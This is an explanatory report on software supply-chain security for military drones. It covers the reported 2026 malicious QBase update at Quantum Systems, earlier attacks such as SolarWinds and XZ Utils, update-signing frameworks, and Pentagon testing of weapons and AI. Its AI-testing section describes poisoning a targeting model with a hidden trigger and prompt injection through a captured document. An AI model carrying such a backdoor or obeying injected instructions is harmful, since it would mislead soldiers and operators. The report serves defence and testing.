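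Whoever controls these codes has power over the army that uses the drones. If the supplier issues them, a break-in at the supplier could ground several armies' drones at once, and a buyer may fear that the supplier's government will withhold the codes in a dispute. An army that issues its own codes avoids this dependence but then has to protect the signing key.

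## Malicious updates and compromised suppliers

A break-in at a drone supplier endangers customers most when the attackers reach the system that sends out updates. They can then mount a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through a supplier's software, updates or staff. Customers' machines accept updates from the supplier that they would reject from anyone else. Updates are meant to change software, so the attackers don't need a flaw in the drone or the ground control station. The same update goes to every customer, so it both gives the attackers access and spreads the attack.

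A malicious update can spread beyond its intended target. According to the Polish radio station RMF24 (2026), a fake update to Ukrainian accounting software infected computers in at least 65 countries in 2017, and Russian military intelligence was reportedly responsible.

### The attack on Quantum Systems

Quantum Systems, a company near Munich, supplies reconnaissance drones to Ukraine and the German armed forces. On 12 November 2026 it announced that it had discovered an intrusion at the end of October. The company described an active cyberattack by hostile actors that its staff and the authorities had contained, and said that users ran no risk in operating its drones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Хакеры проникли в сети Quantum Systems* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Drohnenfirma Quantum* reports that the company did not say what the attackers were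 after.

Public information about the update comes from press reports based on unnamed sources. The Financial Times broke the story. According to *Startup-ul de 7 miliarde de euro care produce drone pentru Ucraina*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of the article, one of the newspaper's sources said the company had told customers that a malicious file had gone out through the update server for QBase, its ground control and mission-planning software.

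According to a fuller account by Der Spiegel, as relayed by RMF24, the attackers broke into the company's network and put a program disguised as a QBase update on its internal servers. The program then went out to servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers, but not to any drone. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber (2026), which says that Der Spiegel relied on security sources, reports instead that the attackers inserted malware into an update prepared for QBase. The difference could matter because a file that the attackers wrote themselves might lack the company's signature, while an update that they altered before it was signed would carry it. None of these accounts says whether the file had a valid signature, or whether QBase checks for one.

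The accounts also disagree about who raised the alarm. RMF24 and TechRadar say customers' staff did, after noticing an update that nobody had scheduled. TecnoAndroid's *Quantum Systems, attacco hacker ai droni tedeschi tramite QBase* says the company itself did, and that it is unclear how many customers installed the file. In both versions, the clue was that the update was unplanned. Any customer can easily check for this if the supplier announces each release through a separate channel, such as a phone call, and the customer holds back anything unannounced.

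Two sources told the Financial Times that the Bundeswehr had stopped flying the company's drones as a precaution, which kept the company out of a recent exercise with the army. Der Spiegel also reported that the Bundeswehr had temporarily grounded its whole fleet of the company's aircraft. The defence ministry would not comment, according to Abendzeitung's *Bayerischer Drohnenhersteller Quantum Systems meldet Cyberangriff* (2026). The company declined to discuss individual customers and said that the fleet was operational. The grounding is officially unconfirmed but fairly credible, because two news organisations reported it from their own sources.

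The attack did not infect any German reconnaissance drones, but it kept them on the ground for a while. TechRadar's headline calls it a failure, though it temporarily succeeded if the attackers' goal was to ground the drones.

The German fleet of Vector drones, which the Bundeswehr calls Falke, began with 14 systems ordered for the army's special forces in 2023, according to a notice from the Bundeswehr's procurement office (BAAINBw, *Marktverfügbare Drohnen für die Bundeswehr*, 2023). Quantum Systems (2025) announced that a newer program, MOSAIC UXS, would let the Falke and Aladin systems work together and shorten pilot training. A single malicious update to a shared program like this could affect both types of drone.

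Nobody has publicly named a culprit. Prosecutors in Bamberg are investigating unknown suspects, and Germany's military counterintelligence, domestic intelligence and information security agencies are also involved. The company says attackers target firms like it because of their work for Ukraine. The attack came a few weeks after Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced in Kyiv that Ukraine would receive thousands of the company's interceptor drones. German domestic intelligence had warned in July that Russia might attack such firms.

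These circumstances make Russia an obvious suspect, but they are not evidence that it carried out the attack. In *Ein Cyberangriff, der viele Fragen aufwirft*, Fromm quotes someone in the industry who says one can only speculate about where such attacks come from. Nothing in the coverage points to North Korea. A week after the company's announcement, TechRadar still reported no named suspect.

### Where other attacks entered

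North Korean hackers have carried out supply-chain attacks on other companies. In March 2026 they compromised Axios, a free software package that many programs use to fetch data from the web. They tricked its main maintainer in a fake online meeting, took over his account and published two malicious versions. These made each computer that installed them download a further package, whose installation script downloaded a remote-access tool. The package registry removed the malicious versions after about three hours. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group that mainly steals money.

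This malware could have infected a drone maker even if its drones did not use Axios, because programmers' laptops and build servers also install such packages. OpenAI said that a process it used to sign its Mac programs had downloaded a malicious version of Axios. The company replaced its signing certificate, although it concluded that the attackers had probably not stolen it.

Investigators also linked North Korea to the 2023 attack on 3CX, which makes a phone program for businesses. The hackers first put malware in a financial trading program at the company that made it, and a 3CX employee installed that program on a personal computer. The hackers then stole the employee's login, reached 3CX's build servers and infected the phone program. 3CX signed the infected program and sent it to customers.

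Russian spies used a build server in their attack on SolarWinds, whose network software served many US agencies, including the one that maintains the nuclear arsenal. Their malware waited until the server compiled the program, swapped one source file for an altered copy, and then restored the original, so anyone who checked the repository would have found nothing wrong. Up to 18,000 customers received the resulting update in 2020, and the spies then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

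The XZ Utils attacker, who used the name "Jia Tan", contributed useful work to the project for about two years and became a maintainer, so no break-in was needed. The hostile code was in the public repository, disguised as test data, but the script that activated it appeared only in the release archive, which few people compare with the repository.

| Attack | Where the hostile code entered | How it came to light |
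|---|---|---|
| Quantum Systems, 2026 | Internal update server, according to press reports | Somebody noticed an unscheduled update |
| Axios, 2026 | Maintainer's account at the package registry | Security companies scanned new packages |
| 3CX, 2023 | Build servers | Customers' security software raised alarms |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Build server, during compilation | A security company investigated a theft of its own tools |
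| XZ Utils, 2024 | Trusted maintainer, through the release archive | An engineer investigated slow logins |

The Axios and 3CX attacks are good evidence that North Korean hackers can get malicious code into software that other companies trust. The hackers seem to have been after money in both cases, and the known later victims of the 3CX attack included cryptocurrency firms. There is no public evidence that they have altered a software update for a weapon.

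### Reviewing changes

A supplier can start by requiring a second programmer to approve every change to the codebase. If the repository server enforces the rule, someone with one stolen login, or one programmer hired under a false name, cannot insert hostile code alone. The rule should also cover build scripts and the labels on training pictures, which reviewers tend to read less carefully than code. A reviewer can still miss well-disguised code, such as the code Jia Tan hid in a test file that was supposed to look damaged.

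Code from outside the company needs other precautions. The supplier can choose the exact version of each package in advance and identify it by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. The supplier can also wait a few days before adopting a new version. A one-day wait would have kept out the malicious Axios packages. But waiting only helps if somebody else examines the new version in the meantime, and it also delays fixes.

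### Building the package twice

A supplier can isolate its builds by creating a fresh machine for each one, giving it no internet access and deleting it afterwards. Malware like that used against SolarWinds could not stay on such a machine from one build to the next. The attackers would have to infect the template used to create the machines, so the template needs as much protection as the build server did.

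A build is reproducible if the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same file. Two teams can then build the package separately and compare hashes. If SolarWinds had built its program a second time on a clean machine, the two hashes would have differed.

Making a build reproducible takes work, because ordinary builds of the same source code differ even without tampering. For example, the compiler may record the time of day or process files in a different order. The second builder must also be independent of the first. An army could do the second build itself, but only if the supplier gives it the source code. Comparing the builds also does not detect hostile code in the source, because both packages would contain it.

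AI models are much harder to reproduce exactly than ordinary software. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the resulting rounding differences can grow during training. Repeating the training would also cost about as much as the original, and would repeat the effect of any poisoned training images. A supplier can at least record the hash of the model weights that its engineers tested, and check that the package contains the same file.

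### Listing the components

The build server should also produce a software bill of materials, a list of every component in the package and its version. When a component is reported as compromised, a supplier with these lists can find the affected products in minutes rather than the days a search might otherwise take.

These lists help a supplier respond to an attack but do not block it. Many cover only what is in the finished product, whereas the Axios malware ran on any computer that installed the package, including programmers' computers. The supplier therefore needs a list for its development tools as well. It should show the lists to its customers but not publish them, since an attacker could use them to learn which old components to look for.

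### Signing the package

The supplier signs a package by calculating its hash and using a private key to turn the hash into a signature. The drone or ground station holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. If anyone alters the package afterwards, its hash changes and the check fails.

Signature checks protect a package on its way to the customer. In July 2026 hackers hijacked the DNS records of CubePilot, an Australian maker of drone autopilots, according to TecnoAndroid. DNS converts a website's name into a numerical address, so attackers who change a company's records can direct its customers' machines to a false update server. A machine that checks signatures would reject any forged package from such a server. Nobody has confirmed that CubePilot's customers were redirected this way, and Defence Connect's *CubePilot boss confirms defence systems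 taken offline after ‘security incident’* reports that nobody had claimed responsibility.

The supplier should keep its private key offline, in a device that never releases it. An engineer then carries each package's hash to the device by hand. If the build server can obtain signatures automatically, attackers who control that server can have their own package signed without stealing the key. Offline signing is a nuisance for a company that releases software every week, so its engineers will be tempted to automate it.

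### Requiring two keys out of three

A supplier can also give keys to three people and have drones accept only packages with at least two of their signatures. Suppose thieves have a 2 per cent chance a year of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent. The chance that they steal exactly two keys is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98, because there are three possible pairs, and the chance that they steal all three is 0.02³. Together this gives

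3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12 per cent, a seventeenth of the risk with a single key. If drones accepted any one of the three signatures, the risk would instead rise to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent.

The benefit of independent keys disappears if the supplier stores them together. If all three are in one safe that thieves have a 2 per cent chance of opening, thieves have the same chance of getting every key. Even a small shared weakness can account for most of the risk. If one administrator looks after all three devices, and thieves have a 1 per cent chance of using that administrator to steal every key, the total risk is about 1.1 per cent, more than nine times as high as with independent keys. The supplier should therefore keep the keys in different buildings under different administrators.

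Requiring all three signatures would cut the risk of theft to eight in a million, but one absent key holder could block an urgent fix. If each holder is unavailable on 5 per cent of days, independently of the others, the supplier would be unable to sign a fix on 14 per cent of days. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce that to 0.7 per cent.

The key holders must also know what they are signing. In 2025, North Korean hackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve each large transfer. The hackers altered the web page where the approvers viewed transfers, so the approvers saw a routine payment but signed a different one. A drone supplier can reduce this risk by having at least two key holders build the package themselves, on separate machines, and sign only if the hashes of their builds match.

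### The Update Framework

Checking one signature on each package does not stop every attack. Someone who controls the update server can keep offering an outdated but genuine package, or hide the existence of a new one. The Update Framework (TUF), a free design that grew out of academic research published in 2010, addresses these attacks by dividing the signing among four roles with separate keys.

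A ground station that uses TUF comes with a root file, which lists the public keys for each role and the number of signatures each role needs. To check for an update, the station first downloads a timestamp file. The server signs a new one about once a day, and each one soon expires, so the station can detect that someone is feeding it old information. The timestamp file points to a snapshot file, which lists the current version of the other signed files and so prevents an attacker from combining old files with new ones. The targets file gives the length and hash of each package. The supplier signs the root and targets files offline, ideally with several keys. The station installs a package only if everything matches and no version number has gone down.

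Intruders who take over the update server may get the timestamp and snapshot keys, which have to be kept online. With these keys they can hide new updates, but they cannot make stations accept a package of their own. If QBase had used this design and the attackers had reached only the server that distributes updates, customers' machines would have rejected the false file.

TUF also makes it easier to recover from the theft of a key. The supplier issues a new root file that replaces the stolen key, and signs it with enough of the old and new root keys that every station accepts the change automatically.

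The expiry dates cause problems for a unit that is often offline. If it loads updates from a memory stick, the stick must also hold the current signed files, because an expired timestamp will block a genuine update. A 30-day timestamp makes this less likely, but someone who controls the unit's connection can hide a fix for up to 30 days. The station also needs a reliable clock, because an attacker who sets it back can make an expired file look current.

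### Uptane

Uptane adapts TUF to cars, which contain many computers from different makers. It uses two repositories. The image repository contains all the approved packages, and the keys that sign them can stay offline. The director repository keeps an inventory of every vehicle and sends each one instructions on what to install. It has to sign these instructions online because they differ from vehicle to vehicle.

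Under Uptane, a drone with a flight controller and a mission computer would send the director a signed list of the versions it is running. The director would reply, for example, that the flight controller should have version 12 and the mission computer version 31. The mission computer would then download both packages and check each package's hash against both repositories before either is installed.

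Attackers who control only the director can choose among genuine packages but cannot add their own. Attackers who control only the image repository and its keys can add a malicious package, but no drone will install it without an instruction from the director. Uptane lets very simple computers, such as one that controls a motor, check only the director's signature. These computers are therefore at risk if attackers control both the director and the computer that passes them packages.

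An army could run the director itself and leave the image repository to the supplier. The drones would then install only versions that the army had approved, so a break-in at the supplier would not be enough to change their software. But the army would have to keep an accurate inventory of thousands of drones, many of which are lost, repaired or lent to other units.

### Releasing an update in stages

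A supplier can send an update to a few machines first and continue only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a malicious update has a 5 per cent chance of giving itself away on each machine, perhaps through a crash or unusual network traffic. The chance that at least one of the first 20 machines reveals it is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or 64 per cent. With 100 machines, the chance is over 99 per cent.

These figures don't apply to malware that does nothing at first. The SolarWinds malware stayed dormant for up to two weeks, and malware intended for a war could wait for years. Testers can move a machine's clock forward to trigger the malware early, but the attackers may have chosen another trigger, such as a location or a particular drone's serial number.

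Customers can also stage updates themselves by holding new packages on their own server and testing them on a few machines. By most accounts, the QBase file was found on such servers.

### Checks on the vehicle

Secure boot checks the drone's software every time the drone starts. The processor contains a small program that nobody can change after manufacture. This program checks the signature on the next program before running it, and that program checks the next, until the operating system and apps are running. If an attacker has altered the stored software, the drone will not run it. The checks should also cover the model weights.

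Secure boot does not stop an exploit that runs only in memory, though restarting the drone should remove it. Secure boot also prevents soldiers from installing their own modifications, which units at the front may need quickly. An army can let a trusted workshop sign modifications with a separate key, but an attacker might steal that key too.

An old version of the software still has a valid signature after the supplier fixes its flaws in a newer version. An attacker who can deliver packages to a drone could therefore reinstall the old version and exploit those flaws. Designers prevent this with a counter in the chip that can only go up. If version 8 fixes a serious flaw, it raises the counter to 8, and the drone will no longer start version 7.

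The unit then cannot return to the earlier version if version 8 turns out to steer badly in cold weather. Suppliers can avoid this by raising the counter only for serious security fixes. They can also add the fix to the old software and release it as version 9. An attacker with the signing keys could exploit the counter by releasing a package with the highest possible number, after which the drones would reject every genuine update.

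### Malicious code with a valid signature

A signature shows who approved a package but does not prove that the package is safe. SolarWinds and 3CX both signed infected software because the hostile code had entered before signing. Secure boot accepts an infected version signed this way, and the anti-rollback counter may then stop the drone from returning to the last clean one. The supplier should therefore keep a clean earlier version ready to release under a higher version number.

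Checking updates more slowly also leaves known flaws open for longer. Suppose an enemy has a 0.5 per cent chance each day of exploiting a flaw that an update would fix. Waiting 14 days exposes the fleet to a risk of

1 − 0.995^14 ≈ 0.068

or 6.8 per cent. Suppose also that one update in 200 is malicious and that the wait would reveal half of those. The wait then prevents a malicious update in only 0.25 per cent of cases. If both outcomes would do equal harm, the unit should install the fix at once. These numbers are invented, but with the same chance of a malicious update, the wait is worthwhile only if the daily risk from the flaw is below about one in 5,600. An update that only adds features can wait, because delaying it leaves no known flaw open.

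If a supplier releases a fix in stages, an enemy that recovers one of the first updated drones can also discover the flaw while most of the fleet still has it. The supplier should therefore try the fix on drones far from the front, then send it to the rest quickly.

A supplier can have a faster route for urgent fixes, but attackers who control its release process will label their own update urgent. The faster route should therefore shorten only the waiting time and still require the second build and both signatures.

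## Testing and approving military software before and after fielding

An army that receives a new drone or a drone software update has to decide whether to connect the drone to its other systems. A valid digital signature does not show that the software is safe enough to use. In the United States, one named person, the authorising official, makes that decision by weighing the risk that remains after testing and, if it is acceptable, signing an "authority to operate". The 2025 memo that criticised the Army's new command system came from an official in this role.

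### How the Pentagon approves a system

A 2018 GAO review of weapon systems described the approval process. The programme office that manages the purchase puts the system in a risk category and chooses security controls, such as encryption and restricted logins. The supplier builds in the controls, assessors check them, and the authorising official decides whether to approve the system. Monitoring continues once the system is in service.

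The programme office also needs a threat model, which describes the attackers the system should withstand. The Pentagon sorts attackers into four tiers. Attackers in the lowest tier, "nascent", know only what is public. "Moderate" attackers use customised malware and can get into more isolated networks, while "advanced" attackers run long operations and may learn the target's design in detail. A North Korean group with a drone's stolen source code would have that detailed knowledge of its design, even if the group's other skills fell short of the top tier.

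Code scanners are cheap enough to run on every version of the software. A red team then attacks the system and tries to combine weaknesses that seem minor on their own. The Pentagon requires cyber testing during development for all its systems, including prototypes that may later connect to its networks, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*.

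Military testers attack the system again under realistic conditions, with its users operating it and other systems connected. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an independent Pentagon office, oversees these tests on major programmes and reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

In 2023 Britain's defence ministry began to replace formal accreditation with an approach called Secure by Design, which makes the people who run a programme responsible for its cyber risk throughout its life. But those people are under pressure to deliver on time. An American authorising official, by contrast, can refuse a system that somebody else is trying to deliver.

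### What testers found from 2012 to 2017

GAO's 2018 review covered six years of tests on American weapons still in development. Nearly all the major systems that went through operational testing had flaws serious enough to threaten their missions.

In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. In another, testers guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems contained commercial or free software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up online. One team showed users a message to insert two quarters to continue. Another could watch the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system.

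A test official told GAO that break-in times are a poor measure of security because a determined enemy can spend months or years on one system. That is a good reason not to compare systems by break-in time, but the short times do show that the testers did not need rare skills.

Programmes did not always fix known flaws. One programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the others to take control. Programme officials said they had identified a solution and blamed the contractor for the failure to apply it.

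Operators often missed the testers' attacks. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing, and another went undetected even though it made no attempt to hide. When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because it often crashed. An intrusion alarm on another system detected the testers, but it was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it.

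The tests probably missed many flaws. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack, although a real enemy might well start there.

Some programme officials complained that the tests were too hard because testers received design details that an enemy would lack. Testers and National Security Agency (NSA) officials replied that these details made up for the greater time and money an enemy could spend. The complaint is even weaker when hackers have already stolen the design, because they then have those details too.

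Many of these weapons had no high-level security requirements when development began, because the Pentagon paid little attention to weapon security until about 2014. The review is therefore a poor guide to the security of a drone designed last year.

### More recent results

Edwards (2019) reported in *DoD’s Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Posture* that red teams found it harder to break into the Pentagon's networks in fiscal 2018. However, DOT&E estimated that defences were not improving faster than attackers' abilities.

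In its latest report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged whether 12 systems could survive enemy action, including cyberattacks. Six could, two partly could and four could not. The failures were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30 per cent) had passed.

The rise to 50 per cent may be due to chance. If the true rate were still 30 per cent, six or more of 12 systems would pass about 12 per cent of the time. DOT&E also assesses different systems each year, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

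DOT&E considered the testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations. Some systems had been fielded before operational testing, and cyber testers were not allowed to test some networks and components.

The Navy has put uncrewed craft into service without completing their tests. In fiscal 2025 it continued to field new versions of the MQ-4C Triton, a large reconnaissance drone, without operational testing. DOT&E has made an initial assessment of how well the Triton would resist a cyberattack, but the findings are classified. The Navy also does not intend to carry out the planned cyber evaluation of a ship that carries uncrewed mine-hunting boats. A Navy red team had attacked such a ship in a test, but DOT&E found the test too narrow to determine how well the ship would resist a cyberattack.

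DOT&E also does not have enough data to judge whether the linked systems that the military's own hackers at US Cyber Command use for their operations would keep working under attack.

More encouragingly, Navy ships reported more of the incidents that red teams staged, which DOT&E credits to specialist defenders and responses planned in advance. Some red teams now keep their access to military networks for long periods, which imitates a state hacker better than a two-week test does.

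DOT&E also recommends cyber assessments of suppliers and of software factories, where developers build and update military software. A test of the finished drone would not reveal that somebody could plant a false update at its maker, as happened at Quantum Systems.

### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut more than half its staff. He argued that it did redundant work and slowed weapons delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Former senior defence officials agreed that the cuts could speed up delivery, but feared losing an independent check.

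The cuts removed nearly 100 civilian posts. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the remaining staff each handle more programmes, or programmes in fields they do not know well, and troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO (2026) adds that a halt to work on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

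Fast-track projects get the least oversight. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Its staff told GAO that the armed services could use the route to avoid some tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) asks Congress to consider explicitly requiring oversight of such projects.

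This does not prove that any particular weapon entered service with a flaw the missing staff would have found, and the armed services have their own testers. But cheap drones and AI software are natural candidates for a fast route, so the gap in testing may be widest for the products that change most quickly.

### From one approval to continuous checks

The older process has a serious weakness when software changes often. Courtney, a US Navy officer, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that an authority to operate usually takes three to six months or longer. A supplier that releases software every week would issue 13 to 26 versions in that time, so the paperwork would describe an outdated version. In the Army, AI software approved for an office network needs a separate assessment to run on a device in the field.

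Slow approval can also leave known flaws unfixed. One programme in GAO's 2018 review had 21 days to install each security fix, but fully testing a fix could take months. Officials had good reason to be cautious, because a bad fix can cause an aircraft to crash.

Security teams scan new software as it joins NGC2, the Army's new command platform, and continue to scan it in use, according to Axios. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands one of the divisions testing NGC2, said that building the whole system and then taking it apart for scanning "would take forever." Army Cyber Command has also assessed the platform's defences during tests over the past year and passed its findings to the developers.

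Continuous scanning is most useful after a system is in service. If somebody publishes a flaw in a free software component, the Army can find out the same day which applications contain it. It could not learn this from an approval signed six months earlier.

In December 2025 GAO also recommended that the Pentagon test in repeated rounds, involve testers in planning each purchase and collect continuing feedback from users. Some of the tests would use digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a weapon. The Pentagon fully accepted 7 of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted 5 and rejected 1.

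Scanners that check each program separately can miss flaws in the design of the whole system. GAO's 2018 review describes a system that gave each user only the access their role required, but sent its internal messages unencrypted. An ordinary user could read an administrator's password in those messages and log in with it. A scanner might miss this flaw. AI tools that search for flaws may do better, but a red team still needs to attack the whole system.

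Constant monitoring can also overwhelm the people who have to respond. Suppose a tool checks each of 40 applications once an hour and wrongly flags one check in 1,000. The number of false alarms a year is

40 × 24 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 350

If attackers compromise one application a year and the tool has a 90 per cent chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 390 is real. Staff may start to ignore the alarms. Automatic quarantine would work without their attention, but with so many false alarms, soldiers would lose a working application almost every day.

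Pressure for speed could also weaken the checks. In January 2026 Hegseth called for the newest AI models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. In his memo, quoted by Courtney, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo also set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The board could usefully remove duplicated paperwork, but it might also remove a test that would have found a serious flaw.

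Courtney proposes matching the checks to the risk. Office chatbots would get an automated check within 72 hours, and tools such as intelligence aids would get a 15-day review if another service had already approved them. Autonomous weapons and targeting software would still go through the full process. This would leave more time for the most important reviews, but the categories should depend on what a system connects to as well as what it does. An attacker could use a harmless chatbot to reach a targeting program on the same network.

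A sensible compromise is to scan every version and bring in a red team whenever the design changes, for example when a drone gains a new radio link or starts accepting data from another supplier's program. Red teams should also return at regular intervals, because attackers' methods change even when the software doesn't.

### Testing an AI model

A code scanner cannot check whether an AI model recognises trucks correctly, so testers have to examine the model's behaviour. A Pentagon manual divides this work into tests of the model alone, the model inside the larger system, and the whole system in use. Courtney notes that the government's test data must be independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise a model could pass a test that uses pictures like those it was trained on and still repeat the Swarm Forge drones' mistake with civilian pickups.

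Ordinary testing can take a long time. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. That result applies only to conditions like those in the test, and an enemy will look for conditions in which the model fails.

Testers can use NIST's standard list of attacks on AI to plan their tests. Attackers can poison the training data, alter the inputs to a finished model, or query the model to learn about its training data. They can also attack a language model through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in its input text. For example, a command and control platform that uses a language model to summarise reports might follow instructions hidden in a captured document. NIST acknowledges that the available attacks are more numerous and powerful than the defences.

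Poisoned data is especially hard to detect by testing. Suppose an attacker has altered the training pictures so that the model ignores any vehicle with a blue square on its roof. The model would pass a test of 10,000 pictures if none of them showed a blue square. Testers with access to the model's weights can search for small patterns that change its answer on many pictures at once. They may still struggle to tell a planted weakness from an accidental one, so they also need records of where the pictures came from and who edited them.

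To test how well a drone's AI model withstands attacks in the field, a red team should have the model's weights and try printed patterns outdoors, at realistic heights, in different weather and against the drone's other sensors.

Courtney found that neither the Pentagon's manual nor the 2026 defence authorisation act requires an adversarial attack as a formal stage of testing AI models. A model could therefore pass every performance test and still be easy to deceive. He recommends requiring such an attack before approval. This seems the most useful change for drones that select or follow targets.

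The Pentagon is still developing methods for testing the security of military AI. In October 2024 DOT&E's cyber assessment programme took part in an event that set AI attack tools against AI defences, and over the following year it ran three working groups on how to test AI. Only one of its 17 special assessments in fiscal 2025 concerned AI, although there may be more in classified work. DARPA's SABER programme aims to build a specialist red team that can attack AI systems under battlefield conditions.

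In 2024 security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also published advice for organisations that run AI systems made by others. They recommend checking a model's hash or signature before use, retesting it after changes, restricting access to the weights and recording inputs and outputs. This advice suits a command platform with full-time administrators better than a cheap drone that flies once.

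### What the rules require of contractors

The main American scheme for checking defence suppliers is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The Pentagon created it in 2020 to make sure companies follow its security requirements, and simplified it in 2024 after complaints about its complexity, according to ThreatBeat's *GAO*. The 2024 version has three levels. Companies that hold only basic contract information assess themselves, while those with more sensitive information may need an outside or government assessor. The Pentagon is adding the requirement to contracts in stages.

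The 2026 defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025, deals with AI more directly. Courtney describes three of its main provisions:

- Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write a policy on AI security. The policy must cover threats such as model tampering, theft of models through their outputs, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks.
- Section 1513 requires a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI, including protection against insiders. It is to extend existing schemes such as CMMC.
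- Section 1533 called for a team to oversee the assessment of AI models by June 2026, with a common assessment framework to follow by June 2027.

These provisions bind the Pentagon and affect a drone maker only when the Pentagon turns them into contract terms or approval rules. A supplier could therefore have a CMMC certificate without undergoing an AI-specific security test.

CMMC also examines how a company protects information on its own systems, not whether its products are secure. Certification should make the company's code harder to steal, but a certified company could still sell a ground control station that doesn't properly check the mission files it reads.

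Volunteers who maintain free software have no Pentagon contract, so these rules do not bind them, even if a drone depends on their code. The American rules also do not cover foreign suppliers that sell only to their own governments. Courtney's proposed "AI bill of materials" would at least tell buyers about outside components. Besides the usual list of software, it would include the training data, any models the supplier started from and the results of adversarial tests.

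GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that 2 of the 24 Pentagon business IT programmes it reviewed had no strategy for reducing cyber threats. These were office systems, not weapons, but attackers can use an office network to reach more sensitive systems.

### Who can ground a fleet

When one drone behaves strangely, somebody has to decide whether the rest should fly. A unit's commander can ground its own drones, and a service headquarters can stop every unit from using them. An authorising official can withdraw permission to connect a system, which may make its drones unusable even if nobody formally grounds them. The supplier may discover the problem first, but it can usually only advise its customers.

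In August 2017 US Army headquarters told units to stop using drones from the Chinese company DJI because of cyber vulnerabilities. It acted on research into the drones' weaknesses and did not announce any attack on them. An army can more easily stop using commercial drones on such evidence, because it can replace them, than a weapon it needs every day.

The evidence has to justify the specific action taken. An unscheduled update is a good reason to stop installing software, but a weak reason to ground drones that have not received it. If a drone's software does not match the approved hash, the unit should stop flying that drone and check every other drone that got the same package. A single crash at the front is weak evidence of tampering, because jamming and accidents bring down many drones there.

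A simple calculation shows why commanders may reasonably choose differently. Let p be the probability that the fleet is compromised, C the harm from flying a compromised fleet for a day, and G the harm from a day without drones. If grounding prevents all of C, it does less harm on average when

p × C > G, or p > G/C

In peacetime, grounding a drone fleet for a day may mean only some missed training. If the harm from flying compromised drones (C) is 50 times the harm from grounding them (G), the commander should ground the fleet once the probability of compromise exceeds 2 per cent. The Bundeswehr's reported grounding of its Quantum Systems drones, which kept them out of an exercise, is close to this case. Grounding can do more harm when a unit is under attack, because the unit may lose soldiers if it cannot see the enemy. If C is only twice G, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

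When a false alarm grounds a drone fleet, the army misses flights and engineers have to examine healthy drones. Soldiers may also ignore the next warning, and the enemy learns what makes the army stop flying. If an enemy could trigger one three-day grounding a month by planting harmless but suspicious files, the fleet would lose 36 days a year, or about 10 per cent of its flying time.

An army can reduce this cost by keeping an accurate list of which drone runs which version, so that it grounds only those with the suspect software. Crews may also be able to switch off only the affected function. For example, if investigators showed that the problem was limited to a Shrike's target-following software, its pilot could still fly it by hand.

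Before the grounded drones fly again, the army should install a clean version of the software and have someone other than the supplier check it. It should leave a few drones untouched, because reinstalling the software can destroy evidence of how the attackers got in. Units also need to practise restoring their drones. In one of the tests GAO reviewed, operators could not restore their weapon system without outside help, which might take days to reach a unit at the front.
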